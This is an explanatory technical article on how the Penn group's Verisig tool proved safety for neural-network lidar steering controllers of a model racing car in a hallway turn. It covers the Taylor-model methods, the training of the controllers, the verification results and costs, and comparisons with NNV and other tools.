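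The new method was roughly ten times as fast as the old one on most of the group's benchmarks, and its error intervals were smaller. With both methods, computing time grows linearly with the number of layers, because each layer repeats the same steps. It grows faster than linearly with the number of neurons per layer.

### When a ray may hit either of two walls

Polynomials work well as long as a single formula gives each lidar reading, but the lidar model has a different formula for each wall.

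In the earlier example, the car is one meter short of the inside corner, which lies 36.9 degrees to the right of the hallway's direction. If the computed set contains headings from 2 to 3 degrees to the right, the lidar ray at 34.5 degrees points between 36.5 and 37.5 degrees to the right, and the corner lies between those angles. For headings up to about 2.4 degrees, the ray passes the corner and hits the front wall after 3.11 to 3.13 meters. For larger headings, it hits the right wall after 1.23 to 1.25 meters.

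Verisig follows two paths, one where the car has the smaller headings and the long reading, and one where it has the larger headings and the short reading. A single range from 1.23 to 3.13 meters would cover both cases, but almost all of the readings in it are ones that no car in the set would receive. Each path has its own steering angles and next states, and Verisig must verify each one separately for the rest of the run. The slice counts as safe only if every path is safe.

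Verisig computes some paths that the car could never take, because it overapproximates the car's possible headings. If the true headings in this example reached at most 2.3 degrees, the ray would always pass the corner, but an overapproximation that reached 2.5 degrees would still create the second path. Verisig cannot distinguish such paths from real ones, so it has to verify them as well.

During the turn, many rays move from one wall to another. Each time the lidar scans while it is uncertain which wall a ray hits, the number of paths can double. If it doubles once for each of *n* rays, there are 2ⁿ paths. That is about 2 million for 21 rays, 2 trillion for 41, and a number with 326 digits for the full scan of 1,081. In the case study, Ivanov and colleagues describe the complexity of verification as exponential in the number of rays.

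The number of paths is usually far below the worst case, partly because many combinations are impossible. For example, if a ray passes the inside corner on its way to the front wall, a ray that points slightly less far to the right cannot hit the right wall. Each split also produces two narrower sets, which are less likely to split again. The verified controllers needed only about one to three paths per slice on average. But larger sets produce more paths, so a controller whose sets spread quickly causes more branching as well as larger errors.

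Controllers can also cause branching. In another of the group's benchmarks, a neural network controls a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, by choosing among eight fixed commands. When the computed set allows more than one command, Verisig must follow each, and this can happen at every control step. The racing controllers avoid this branching because their steering angle varies continuously.

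### The wrapping effect

Even on a single path, the sets tend to grow. The main cause is the *wrapping effect*. When a simple shape encloses a set of a different shape, it also encloses some empty space, and the next step treats this space as if it contained real states.

This can add up quickly. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright square gives a new square with sides 1.41 times as long and twice the area. Rotating and enclosing the new square enlarges it by the same factor again. After eight rotations, the original square would be back where it started, but the enclosing square would have sides 16 times as long.

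Taylor models avoid much of this because a polynomial can describe a tilted or curved set. But the multiplication rule uses Int(*p*₁) and Int(*p*₂), which replace each polynomial with an interval. Doing this for several polynomials at once encloses the set in a box aligned with the axes. If the set lies at an angle, the box is mostly empty, which makes the error intervals grow. In the closed loop, these larger intervals then pass through the car's equations and the lidar formula into the next control step.

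In the journal article, Ivanov and colleagues tried different starting sets for a benchmark in which one car follows another. The true reachable sets hardly changed, but the computed sets grew much more with uncertainty in the starting speed than with uncertainty in the starting position. In the racing study, only the starting position varies.

### How Verisig 2.0 keeps the sets small

Verisig 2.0 applies two older techniques from the analysis of hybrid systems to neural networks. The first, *preconditioning*, rotates the coordinate axes to fit the set before the tool computes any boxes.

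Consider the weighted sums that enter one layer. Together they form a list of Taylor models, which one can write as

*c* + *Ms* + *N*(*s*) + *I*.

Here *s* is a list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The list *c* contains the constants, the matrix *M* the coefficients of the linear terms, *N* the higher-order terms, and *I* the error intervals. The squares and cubes of the numbers in *s* are also at most 1 in size, so the linear terms usually contribute most to the size of the box, and *M* is a good guide to the shape of the set.

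The tool factors *M* into a product *QR*, a standard operation in linear algebra. The columns of *Q* are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so they can serve as new axes. *R* has only zeros below its diagonal and describes the set relative to these axes. The list of Taylor models then splits into an inner and an outer part:

inner part: *z* = *Rs* + *Q*ᵀ*N*(*s*) + *Q*ᵀ*I*

outer part: *c* + *Qz*

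Here *Q*ᵀ, the transpose of *Q*, reverses the rotation. The tool computes the neurons' approximations from the outer part alone, which has no error interval and consists of perpendicular directions. It then substitutes the inner part for *z* and repeats the procedure at the next layer. If it kept the two parts separate throughout the network, the benefit would decline after the first layer, because most of the variation would remain in the inner part.

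A small example shows how much a rotation can help. Suppose two neurons receive the sums 0.3*s*₁ + 0.02*s*₂ and 0.4*s*₁ + 0.11*s*₂. The possible pairs form a long, thin parallelogram with an area of 0.10. An upright box around it extends 0.32 to either side in one direction and 0.51 in the other, for an area of 0.65. The factorization gives

*Q* = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6] and *R* = [0.5, 0.1; 0, 0.05],

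with a semicolon between the rows. Along the new axes, the set extends 0.6 in one direction and only 0.05 in the other, so the box has an area of 0.12. The upright box is more than six times as large as the set, and the rotated one is only a fifth larger.

Over a long run, error intervals can become large despite preconditioning. Once they make up much of a set, a Taylor model loses its advantage over a plain range, because most of the uncertainty is no longer in the polynomial. The second technique, *shrink wrapping*, then moves the errors back into the polynomial. Suppose a variable has the Taylor model 0.3*s* + [−0.01, 0.01]. All its values lie between −0.31 and 0.31, so the tool can replace the model with 0.31*r*, where *r* is a new number between −1 and 1. The new model has no error interval, and later steps can track *r* as exactly as they tracked *s*.

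Despite its name, shrink wrapping makes the set slightly larger or leaves it the same size. More seriously, the version that Ivanov and colleagues chose gives each variable a new number of its own, which loses the connection between, say, the car's position and its heading. Earlier versions preserved more of the set's shape, but in the group's first experiments the simple version was no less precise. To avoid discarding information too often, the tool applies shrink wrapping only when the error interval is larger than one millionth and makes up more than 1 percent of the variable's total range. In the example, the interval makes up about 3 percent.

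Verisig 2.0 can also compute the neurons of a layer in parallel on different processor cores, because each neuron depends only on the previous layer. This helps most with wide networks. On a benchmark with 200 neurons per layer, 40 cores were about 3.5 times as fast as one. For the racing car, with 64 neurons per layer, they reduced the running time by only about 7 percent, because most of the computation there is for the plant. The smaller sets help the racing car more, since even on one core Verisig 2.0 was about 14 times as fast as its predecessor.

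### Which version the 2020 study used

The case study predates Verisig 2.0, so it used either the original method or the first Taylor-model version, and its text suggests the original. Ivanov and colleagues write in the study that Verisig transforms the network into an equivalent hybrid system, which Flow* then analyzes, and they cite the 2019 paper for the tool. In the journal article, they list the racing study among their preliminary work and present the Taylor models for neurons as new.

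The case study's running times, however, suggest that it did not use the original method. The network accounted for only about 10 percent of the total time. If the original method had produced these times, computing the network instantly would have directly removed only that tenth. Yet the journal article reports that the Taylor-model version reduced the time for a 64-neuron racing controller from more than a day, on some slices, to under an hour. The case study's averages for controllers of this size with 21 rays are between one and two and a half hours.

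A comparison with the group's first benchmark supports the same conclusion. In that benchmark, a network with two layers of 16 neurons drives an underpowered car up a hill. In the 2019 paper, the original method took 8 to 24 minutes for each slice, over roughly 100 steps. The racing study's 64-neuron controllers with 21 rays have four times as many neurons per layer, but the method spent only 6 to 14 minutes on the network.

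Running times from different papers are weak evidence of which version the case study used, because the computers and settings differ. In the Verisig 2.0 paper, the older Verisig took more than 14 hours on a half-centimeter slice of the racing benchmark, although it was apparently the same Taylor-model version that had taken less than an hour in the journal article. The case study probably used the Taylor-model version or an early form of it, but its text describes only the original version. This could be checked in the group's published code.

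The completed proofs hold whichever version the group used, because both compute sets that contain every reachable state. But the original method produces larger error intervals, so if the group used it, some of the controllers they could not verify might have passed with the Taylor-model version.

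## Which controllers were trained, and what was proved about them?

Verisig can verify a network only after its weights are final. Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 networks on the model of the car and the hallway, and completed the proof for ten of them, all of which steer from 21 lidar rays.

### How the networks learned to steer

After each step of a simulated drive, the training algorithm receives a reward and changes the network's weights to increase the total reward. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms compare a fixed list of possible actions, which does not suit a car that can choose any steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The group therefore used two algorithms for continuous actions, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor, twin delayed DDPG (TD3).

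DDPG trains two networks together. The *actor* takes a scan and outputs a steering angle. The *critic* takes a scan and a steering angle, and estimates how much reward the car will collect if it steers at that angle now and follows the actor afterward. After training, only the actor is used to steer the car.

The critic learns from a consistency condition called the Bellman equation:

value now = reward for this step + *γ* × value one step later

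The number *γ* is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less. For example, if *γ* is 0.99 and the car receives 10 points for each safe step and −100 for a crash, a car that will drive safely forever has a value of 10 / (1 − 0.99), or 1,000. A car that will crash after one more safe step has a value of 10 + 0.99 × (−100), or −89, and one that will crash after ten more safe steps has a value of about 5. Ten steps take one second, so the value is already far below 1,000 while the car may still have time to turn.

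The critic's estimate varies smoothly with the steering angle, so DDPG can calculate whether a slightly larger or smaller angle would raise the estimate and adjust the actor's weights accordingly.

In this procedure, the actor drifts toward whichever angle has the highest estimate, even when that estimate is too high. TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, and it adds a little noise to the steering angle when it computes the value one step later, so that similar angles receive similar values. Ivanov and colleagues mention only the second critic, which they say makes training more stable. They also tried an algorithm based on normalized advantage functions, but could not train good controllers with its developers' code.

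### The reward

The reward for a step without a crash is

*r* = 10 − 0.05*δ*²,

where *δ* is the steering angle. A crash brings −100 points. The first term encourages the car to stay clear of the walls. The second penalizes large steering angles, because the group wanted "smooth" controllers that would be easier to verify.

The size of the penalty depends on the unit of *δ*. Ivanov and colleagues write that they use degrees in the paper for clarity, although the car's equations take radians. In degrees, the penalty for steering at the 15-degree limit is 0.05 × 225, or 11.25 points per step, which is more than the 10 points the car gains by surviving. The two terms are equal at about 14.1 degrees. In radians, the penalty for the same steering would be about 0.003 points and would hardly matter, so the formula almost certainly uses degrees. The group's training code would show which unit was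 used.

The group did not apply the penalty in turns, in order to avoid a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. They don't describe this optimum, but judging from the size of the penalty, it may have been not steering at all. If a network early in training steered fully to the right for the last half second before the front wall and still hit it, the penalty would make it lose 56 points more over those five steps than if it had driven straight into the wall at the same moment. The network would then learn not to steer. Even a successful 90-degree turn, which takes about 11 steps at full lock and top speed, would lose 124 points, more than a crash. Only the points from the safe steps after the turn would make up for that loss.

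The penalty is also an indirect way to make a controller smooth, because it depends on the size of the steering angle and not on how abruptly the angle changes. A controller that alternates between 3 degrees left and 3 degrees right at every scan loses only 0.45 points per step. The penalty doesn't apply in the turn, where rays switch from one wall to another and the steering has to change most.

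The formula does not reward progress along the track. Such a reward is hardly necessary, because the throttle is constant and the car cannot stop. The car also cannot drive in circles, since its smallest circle is almost 3.4 meters across and the hallway is 1.5 meters wide. The formula does not penalize passing close to a wall without touching it, although the proof later requires a distance of 0.3 meters.

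### Sixteen small networks

All the controllers have two hidden layers, with either 64 or 128 neurons in each, and every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of the whole layer before it. The single output neuron uses tanh like the rest, and the controller multiplies its output by 15:

*δ* = 15 tanh(*z*),

where *z* is the weighted sum that enters the output neuron. This scaling sets the 15-degree limit.

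The networks are small. With 21 rays as input, a network has 5,633 parameters if each layer has 64 neurons and 19,457 if each has 128. The controller has no memory and receives no speed reading, so it outputs the same steering angle for a given scan whether the car is accelerating or at top speed.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many places in the input, are easier to train on large scans. Ivanov and colleagues avoided them because existing verification tools have to unroll each convolutional layer into a fully connected layer with many neurons.

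For 21 rays, the group trained 12 controllers, three for each combination of algorithm and network size. The three differ only in how training turned out. For 41 and 61 rays, the group used only TD3 and trained one controller of each size for each ray count, adding four more.

### The safety property

Let *x*₀ be the car's starting position across the hallway, measured from the middle. The property that the group wanted to prove is:

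for every *x*₀ between −0.1 and 0.1 meters, and at every time from 0 to 7 seconds, the car is more than 0.3 meters from the walls.

The car may therefore use the middle 90 centimeters of the hallway, and it begins with at least 35 centimeters to spare.

The property doesn't explicitly require a turn, but because the throttle is constant, the car can satisfy it only by turning the corner. The car covers about 15 meters in seven seconds, and in later simulations of the same car it starts 9 meters from the front wall. Apart from requiring the car to keep its distance from the walls, the property doesn't restrict its position or heading in the next hallway, so a proof for one turn does not automatically extend to the next.

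The property also allows the car to weave any amount within the 90 centimeters. Two cars that start a millimeter apart may follow quite different routes, and the controller satisfies the property if both routes stay clear of the walls.

### Ten complete proofs

The group divided the 20-centimeter band into subsets and ran Verisig on each one. They began with 40 subsets, each 0.5 centimeters wide. If the proof failed because the computed sets became too large, they tried again with 100 subsets of 0.2 centimeters, and then with 200 of 0.1 centimeters. If a controller still did not pass, they stopped the computation after ten hours and recorded "DNF", for "did not finish".

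The following table gives the published results. Times and path counts are averages per subset. The last column is the average time multiplied by the number of subsets.

| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Rays | Controller | Subset width | Network time | Total time | Paths | Computing time for the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 355 s | 4,126 s | 1.32 | 115 h |
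| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 437 s | 5,652 s | 1.975 | 63 h |
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 3 | DNF | | | | |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 2,929 s | 16,758 s | 2.13 | 466 h |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 2,744 s | 16,308 s | 1.48 | 453 h |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 3 | DNF | | | | |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 553 s | 4,731 s | 2.2 | 53 h |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 853 s | 8,094 s | 2.75 | 90 h |
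| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 724 s | 8,641 s | 2.725 | 96 h |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 4,336 s | 22,994 s | 3.025 | 255 h |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 4,059 s | 21,173 s | 2.9 | 235 h |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 2,689 s | 13,573 s | 1.775 | 151 h |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 | 0.2 cm, 2 subsets unfinished | 634 s | 11,915 s | 2.102 | over 324 h |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 1 | DNF | | | | |
| TD3 | 64 | 61 | 1 | DNF | | | | |
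| TD3 | 128 | 61 | 1 | DNF | | | | |

Ten of the 12 controllers with 21 rays passed verification, including all six trained with TD3. With any of these ten, the modeled car keeps its distance from the walls wherever in the band it starts.

For the controller with 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, Verisig proved the property on 98 of the 100 subsets of the starting band. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the runs on the other two subsets, which together cover 4 millimeters, after 24 hours. The proof for this controller is therefore incomplete, because it does not rule out a crash from those positions, though nothing suggests that one would happen. Cutting the two subsets in half might have allowed Verisig to complete the proof, but the group does not report trying this.

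Verisig's reported limits are networks with two layers of 128 neurons each and scans with around 40 rays. These limits come from different controllers, and Verisig did not finish verifying the controller that had both 128 neurons per layer and 41 rays.

The evidence for a limit near 40 rays consists of only four controllers. With TD3, all six controllers with 21 rays passed, and none of the four with more rays passed completely, which strongly suggests that additional rays make the proof harder. But a single training run can produce an unusually difficult controller, as the failures of two other 21-ray controllers show. The time limit may also have contributed. For TD3 controllers with 21 rays, verification took about 2.7 times as long with 128 neurons per layer as with 64. If the same factor applied at 41 rays, the larger controller would need about nine hours per subset, just below the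 ten-hour limit. This rough extrapolation suggests that Verisig might have finished some of that controller's subsets with more time.

Ivanov and colleagues' preprint reported complete proofs for only seven of the 12 controllers. It marked all three DDPG controllers with 128 neurons per layer as DNF, and reported that the tool had crashed on one of the TD3 controllers of that size. The two TD3 controllers of that size that passed took 3,760 and 5,954 seconds per subset, compared with 22,994 and 21,173 in the published table. The preprint's times look odd because they include less network time than the 64-neuron controllers needed. The group does not explain the change, so the published running times are the better ones to cite for the larger networks.

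### What the proofs cost

The fastest complete proof, for the first TD3 controller with 64 neurons per layer, took 53 hours of computing to cover seven seconds of driving. The first DDPG controller of the same size took less time per subset, but its proof required 100 subsets instead of 40, for a total of 115 hours. Together, the ten complete proofs took about 1,980 hours, or 82 days, excluding failed attempts with wider subsets and time spent on controllers that never passed.

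The subsets are independent, so the group could verify them in parallel instead of waiting 82 days. Their machine had 80 cores running at 1.2 gigahertz, and each core could work on a different subset. If all the cores had been busy all the time, the ten proofs would have taken about 25 hours. However, Flow* could use only one core per subset, so no proof could finish before its slowest subset did. Ivanov and colleagues note in the 2021 journal article that verification times can vary drastically between subsets of this benchmark because of the lidar model.

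Verification would take much longer if the car's starting conditions could vary in more than its position across the hallway. If the starting heading could also vary over a small range, and the group split that range into ten pieces, the 40 subsets would become 400. At the same time per subset, the fastest proof would take 526 hours instead of 53. Letting the starting speed vary as well would multiply the time again.

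### Few paths, but expensive ones

The 21-ray controllers that passed averaged 1.3 to 3.0 paths per subset, compared with a worst case of about two million, although Ivanov and colleagues warn that the number of paths can grow exponentially.

The averages also show roughly how often the computation branched. For the first DDPG controller, 1.32 paths per subset over 100 subsets makes 132 paths. Each subset has at least one path, so at most 32 of the 100 branched. For the 41-ray controller, the average of 2.102 corresponds to 206 paths over 98 subsets, so it leaves out the two unfinished subsets, which may well have had the most paths.

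Dividing the average time by the average number of paths gives a rough estimate of the time per path, since paths share computation before they split. For controllers with 21 rays, the estimate is 36 to 53 minutes with 64 neurons per layer and two to three hours with 128. Among the controllers that passed, the one with 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer took about 94 minutes per path, roughly twice as long as the comparable 21-ray controllers, but had almost the same number of paths.

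These path counts do not refute the claim of exponential growth, because the table has them only for controllers that Verisig could handle. Verification would not have finished for a controller whose paths multiplied rapidly. The results do show that a well-behaved controller can have far fewer paths than the worst case with 21 rays, and on most subsets with 41.

A controller with fewer paths can take less time to verify than another of the same size. The third TD3 controller with 128 neurons had 1.775 paths per subset and took 13,573 seconds, while the first had 3.025 and took 22,994. Fewer paths can also make a larger network faster to verify than a smaller one, but this didn't happen between the two network sizes in the published table, where every 128-neuron controller took longer per subset than every 64-neuron controller with 21 rays.

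### The network's share of the time

Ivanov and colleagues state that the network accounts for roughly 10 percent of the verification time, and conclude that the plant remains a great challenge. That figure fits the 21-ray controllers with 64 neurons per layer, where the share is 8 to 12 percent. The share rises to 17 to 20 percent for 21-ray controllers with 128 neurons per layer, and is only 5 percent for the 41-ray controller. The preprint contains the same sentence, but its shares ranged from 5 to 12 percent, so the sentence was probably written before the published times for the larger networks were available.

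Most of the time still goes to the car and the lidar, which supports the group's conclusion, but some of the time counted under the plant seems to be due to the network. Among the TD3 controllers with 21 rays, doubling the width of the layers multiplied the network time by about 5 and the rest of the time by 2.4, even though the car and the hallway had not changed and the average number of paths was almost the same. One possible reason is that the combined hybrid system has more variables when the network is larger, and Flow* has to track them while it computes the car's motion. Another is that larger networks produce steering angles with more complicated Taylor models, which make the plant's equations slower to process.

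### What the width of a subset shows about a controller

A controller that passes only with narrow subsets is probably sensitive to small changes in its input. The starting uncertainty, the car and the hallway are the same for all the controllers, so the main difference is how strongly each network responds when the readings change.

A small difference in this response becomes large over 70 control steps. Suppose the width of the computed set grows by 5 percent per step. A subset 0.5 centimeters wide then grows to 15 centimeters. At 7 percent per step, it reaches 57 centimeters, which would leave little room in a 90-centimeter lane. A subset that starts at 0.2 centimeters grows to only 23 centimeters at that rate. Real sets don't grow at a constant rate, but this is why a proof that fails for a wide subset can succeed for a narrower one, and why a sensitive controller needs narrower subsets.

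Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated runs of four controllers. The first DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer and the second with 128 had required subsets of 0.2 centimeters, and their paths through the hallway varied drastically with the car's starting position. The runs of two TD3 controllers that had passed with 0.5 centimeters were much more alike. The published table lists complete proofs for all four controllers, so even the erratic ones keep their distance from the walls in the model. The group reports that the two DDPG controllers also drove unsafely in the real hallway.

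The training algorithm seems to affect sensitivity more than network size does. All six TD3 controllers with 21 rays passed at 0.5 centimeters. One of the six DDPG controllers did, three passed only at 0.2 centimeters, and two never passed. By this measure, a TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer was easier to verify than most of the DDPG controllers with 64. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large but smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. The noise that TD3 adds during training may help make its controllers smoother, but the group did not test this, and three controllers per setup are too few to say how reliable the difference is.

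Subset width is a crude measure of sensitivity. It has only three possible values, and the group chose one width for the whole band, so a few difficult subsets can determine the result for a controller that is smooth everywhere else. Width also depends on the verification tool, since a set may grow because of overapproximation as well as because the car's true positions spread out. Simulated runs contain no overapproximation, so they can help to tell the two causes apart, and they do show real sensitivity for the two DDPG controllers. In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues wrote that a smaller subset means that a network is "potentially" less robust, which fits the evidence better than the published version, where they dropped the qualification.

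### A faster tool on one subset

In 2021, Ivanov and colleagues returned to the racing car and reported that Verisig 2.0 had verified a controller with 21 lidar rays and 64 neurons per layer. Verification took 3,411 seconds on 40 cores and 3,654 seconds on one. The older Verisig took 52,021 seconds on the same machine, 14 to 15 times as long.

These times are for a single subset, in which the starting position varies by half a centimeter (−0.0025 to 0.0025 meters), one fortieth of the original band. The benchmark table also lists an interval of the same size for *x*₃, the symbol for the car's speed in that row. This could be a small extra uncertainty, of 2.5 millimeters per second either side of zero, for a car that starts from rest, or it could be a misprint. Ivanov and colleagues do not identify the controller, and they describe the property only as "no crash" and refer to the case study.

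At the same speed, all 40 subsets would take about 41 hours with Verisig 2.0 on one core and 578 hours with the older version. This projection is unreliable because times can vary widely between subsets of the same controller. It also fits poorly with the case study, where 64-neuron controllers with 21 rays averaged between 4,126 and 8,641 seconds per subset on a slower processor. Verisig 2.0's time of 3,654 seconds is only 1.1 to 2.4 times faster than those averages.

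The benchmark subset may be unusually hard, with many paths, or the group may have used different settings. The second interval could also have slowed the older tool. The comparison on one machine shows that Verisig 2.0 is much faster on this problem, but not that a proof for the whole band is now 15 times faster.

The benchmark also did not test whether the new version could handle more rays. Its racing controller has 21, and Ivanov and colleagues still gave 41 as the most measurements that closed-loop methods had been evaluated on, citing the 2020 case study.

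## Why could NNV and other tools not verify this car?

Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with two tools from other groups, NNV and ReachNN*. Their results table lists "N/A" for both tools on the racing car because neither could handle a plant that switches between formulas, and the lidar model switches whenever a ray moves from one wall to another. So neither tool was tested on whether it could prove the car safe.

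### Star sets

NNV is a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe several ways to represent a set of values, of which the *star set* gave the best results in their tests. A star set has a center *c*, some directions *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. It contains all the points

*c* + *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*v*ₘ

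for which the numbers *α*₁ to *α*ₘ satisfy the constraints.

In the half-centimeter slice from the middle of the hallway, the rays 11.5 degrees to the left and right each read 3.762 meters, give or take 1.25 centimeters. As a star set, these two readings have the center (3.762, 3.762), the single direction (0.0125, −0.0125), and the constraint that *α* lies between −1 and 1. If a neuron computes half the left reading minus half the right one, the result is exactly 0.0125*α*. Weighted sums turn one star set into another without any error and preserve the relationship between the two readings.

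The activation function is harder to handle. If the neuron uses ReLU, NNV's exact method splits the star set in two because the function bends at zero. The output is 0.0125*α* for *α* between 0 and 1, and zero for *α* between −1 and 0. Further neurons can split each part again, so NNV also has an approximate method that keeps a single, slightly larger star set. Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on one property of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The exact method settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds. The approximate method took 52 seconds and proved the property for 29 networks, while a method that uses simpler shapes called zonotopes proved it for only two.

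The racing controllers use tanh, which curves everywhere, so a star set can't represent it exactly, however finely the input range is split. NNV has to enclose the curve with straight lines. For inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, three lines can form a triangle around the curve that is about 0.007 high at its tallest point. Verisig's second-order Taylor models can curve too, so they enclose tanh far more tightly.

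### What gets lost between the network and the car

Once NNV has computed the set of possible control commands, a separate program computes how the plant moves. For nonlinear plants, this program is the reachability tool CORA. The resulting set of states goes back to the network, and the two programs alternate until the end of the run.

The handover can lose the connection between where the car is and how it steers. In the slice above, a car that is 2.5 millimeters to either side of the middle steers 0.3 degrees back toward it. At top speed, the car is about 2.2 millimeters from the middle a tenth of a second later. If the second program receives only a range of positions and a range of steering angles, it must also allow for a car that is already too far left and steers further left. That car would end up 2.8 millimeters from the middle, so the computed set widens even though the real cars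 converge.

This is an extreme case, since NNV can pass on more than plain ranges. According to Tran and colleagues, star sets preserve the relationship between states and commands when the plant is linear, because the same variables describe both. But the racing car is nonlinear, so it would need the alternating method even if its lidar never switched from one wall to another.

In their 2021 journal article, Ivanov and colleagues measured the difference on a problem both tools could handle, adaptive cruise control. One car follows another on a straight road, and the car in front suddenly brakes. A network with three hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons controls the car behind, which must keep a safe distance for five seconds. The group used time steps of 0.005 seconds in Flow* and 0.001 seconds in CORA so that the tools would have similar running times.

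When the leading car started between 90 and 91 meters along the road, NNV's computed set was more than three times as large as Verisig's at the end of the run. When the starting range was two meters wide, NNV's set was twice as large. Both tools overestimated the true set considerably. Verisig took 50 to 100 percent longer on each subset, but the group found no other settings that made NNV's sets significantly smaller.

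Ivanov and colleagues thought the alternation between network and plant was the likely cause. In the Verisig 2.0 paper, though, they attribute NNV's errors mostly to its developers' decision to optimize it for ReLU networks. The experiment can't separate these causes because it changed both how the tool handles the loop and how it approximates tanh.

Some evidence suggests that tanh matters a lot. The *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) presents results from a competition in which each team ran its own tool. NNV, again alternating between network and plant, proved the cruise-control property for a ReLU controller on a benchmark where the leading car can start anywhere from 90 to 110 meters along the road. The Penn team proved the property for a tanh controller, but only for starting positions from 90 to 91 meters. The controllers were different, so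 these results are not a fair comparison of the tools, but they do suggest that alternating need not by itself prevent a proof.

### "N/A" is not a failed proof

The Verisig 2.0 paper covers ten benchmarks, some with more than one controller, for a total of 17 cases. Counting the entries in its results table gives:

| Tool | Proved | Unknown | Crashed | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
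| Older Verisig | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| ReachNN* | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 2 | 4 |

"Unknown" means that the tool ran but its computed sets grew too large for a proof. Narrower slices or smaller time steps may make a proof possible. When a proof fails, NNV also simulates 1,000 random starting points to look for counterexamples, which would show that the controller can behave unsafely. In their own cruise-control test, Tran and colleagues found unsafe runs this way for all six ranges of starting speed they tried. For three of those ranges, NNV had proved the same controller safe in a simpler, linear model without friction.

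An "N/A" result gives the user no information about the controller, and narrower slices don't help. The 2020 version of NNV required a plant described by one set of linear or nonlinear equations. It had no way to express the rules the lidar model needs, such as "if the ray points further right than the inside corner, use the formula for the right wall". Someone could have written a program around NNV to check the rays at every step, cut the set wherever a ray might hit either of two walls, and start a separate run for each part, but that program would have been most of a hybrid-system tool.

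ReachNN* had the same limitation and would probably also have struggled with the network's 21 lidar inputs. It evaluates the network at many sample points and fits a polynomial to the results, which works with any activation function and does well when the network has only a few inputs. Here, even a coarse grid of three values per lidar reading would have about 10 billion points. One could instead treat the lidar and the network together as a function of the three numbers that give the car's position and heading, but that function jumps when a ray passes the inside corner, and polynomials fit jumps badly.

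For the journal article, Ivanov and colleagues also built a comparison method based on mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver handles linear constraints and yes-or-no choices. They replaced each tanh curve with about 100 straight line segments. The method analyzes the network alone and needs a separate range for every input, so they did not apply it to the racing car. On cruise control, with five inputs, most runs took more than an hour, and the approximation error was about ten times that of the Taylor models.

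### How far to trust the comparison

Verisig's developers at Penn ran all of these tests, and they chose problems that suit it. Every controller uses sigmoid or tanh because Verisig supports no other activation functions. NNV can spread its work over many processor cores for ReLU networks, but not for sigmoid or tanh networks. The three benchmarks with "N/A" entries (the racing car, the quadrotor and the hill-climbing car) are also the three that the Penn group introduced. Of the other seven, six came from the literature on ReachNN* and one from NNV's developers.

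The "N/A" for NNV is still well supported, because Tran and colleagues' own 2020 feature list includes linear and nonlinear plants but no hybrid ones. They also describe Verisig as efficient for nonlinear plants with sigmoid and tanh controllers.

Results from the competition, where NNV's developers could choose the settings, give some support for the difference in precision. One problem there is a cart on a spring, stabilized by a rotating weight. For the version with a sigmoid controller, NNV returned "unknown" even from a smaller starting set than the benchmark specified, while the Penn team reported that Verisig's sets stayed tight.

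### An earlier proof with fixed rays

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) is the nearest predecessor. Its robot also steered by lidar, but the lidar rays kept a fixed orientation in the room as the robot moved. The robot had linear dynamics and a ReLU network.

Fixed rays make the geometry much easier. A ray that points 35 degrees from the perpendicular to a wall is 1.22 times as long as the distance to that wall, so its reading is a linear function of the robot's position. The robot's position also determines which wall the ray hits, and the boundary between the two cases is a straight line through the corner. One can therefore divide the floor into straight-edged regions before the robot moves, and within each region a single linear formula gives every reading.

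If the readings and motion are linear and the network uses ReLU, the whole problem is piecewise linear, and a solver can search through the combinations of pieces. Tran and colleagues call this approach promising for linear plants because it is sound and complete, meaning it proves only true statements and can in principle settle every case.

The racing car's lidar rays turn with the car, so the readings are no longer linear in its position. Dividing up the floor is not enough to determine which wall a ray hits, because the scan also depends on the car's heading. The car's motion is also nonlinear, so Sun, Khedr and Shoukry's method would not apply even if the lidar were simpler.

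### Has another tool verified it since?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof for the Penn lidar car with NNV, CORA, JuliaReach or POLAR-Express. The last two are more recent tools that also use Taylor models. The absence of a proof is hard to confirm, because such a result could be one row in a table in a paper about something else.

The natural place for one would be ARCH-COMP, the competition mentioned above. It has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. Its organizers call it friendly and do not rank the tools. The 2021 edition had seven benchmarks: cruise control, the cart on a spring, a simple car model, aircraft collision avoidance, two pendulums and an airplane. None used lidar, and no controller had more than 12 inputs. Johnson and colleagues wrote that they wanted to add hybrid plants, which they called "very challenging" for the tools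 of the time.

Two years later there were still none. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists ten benchmarks, with a rotating rigid body, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft as the additions. The tools had improved considerably. CORA proved or refuted the property on every benchmark except the spacecraft. The quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, took about six minutes.

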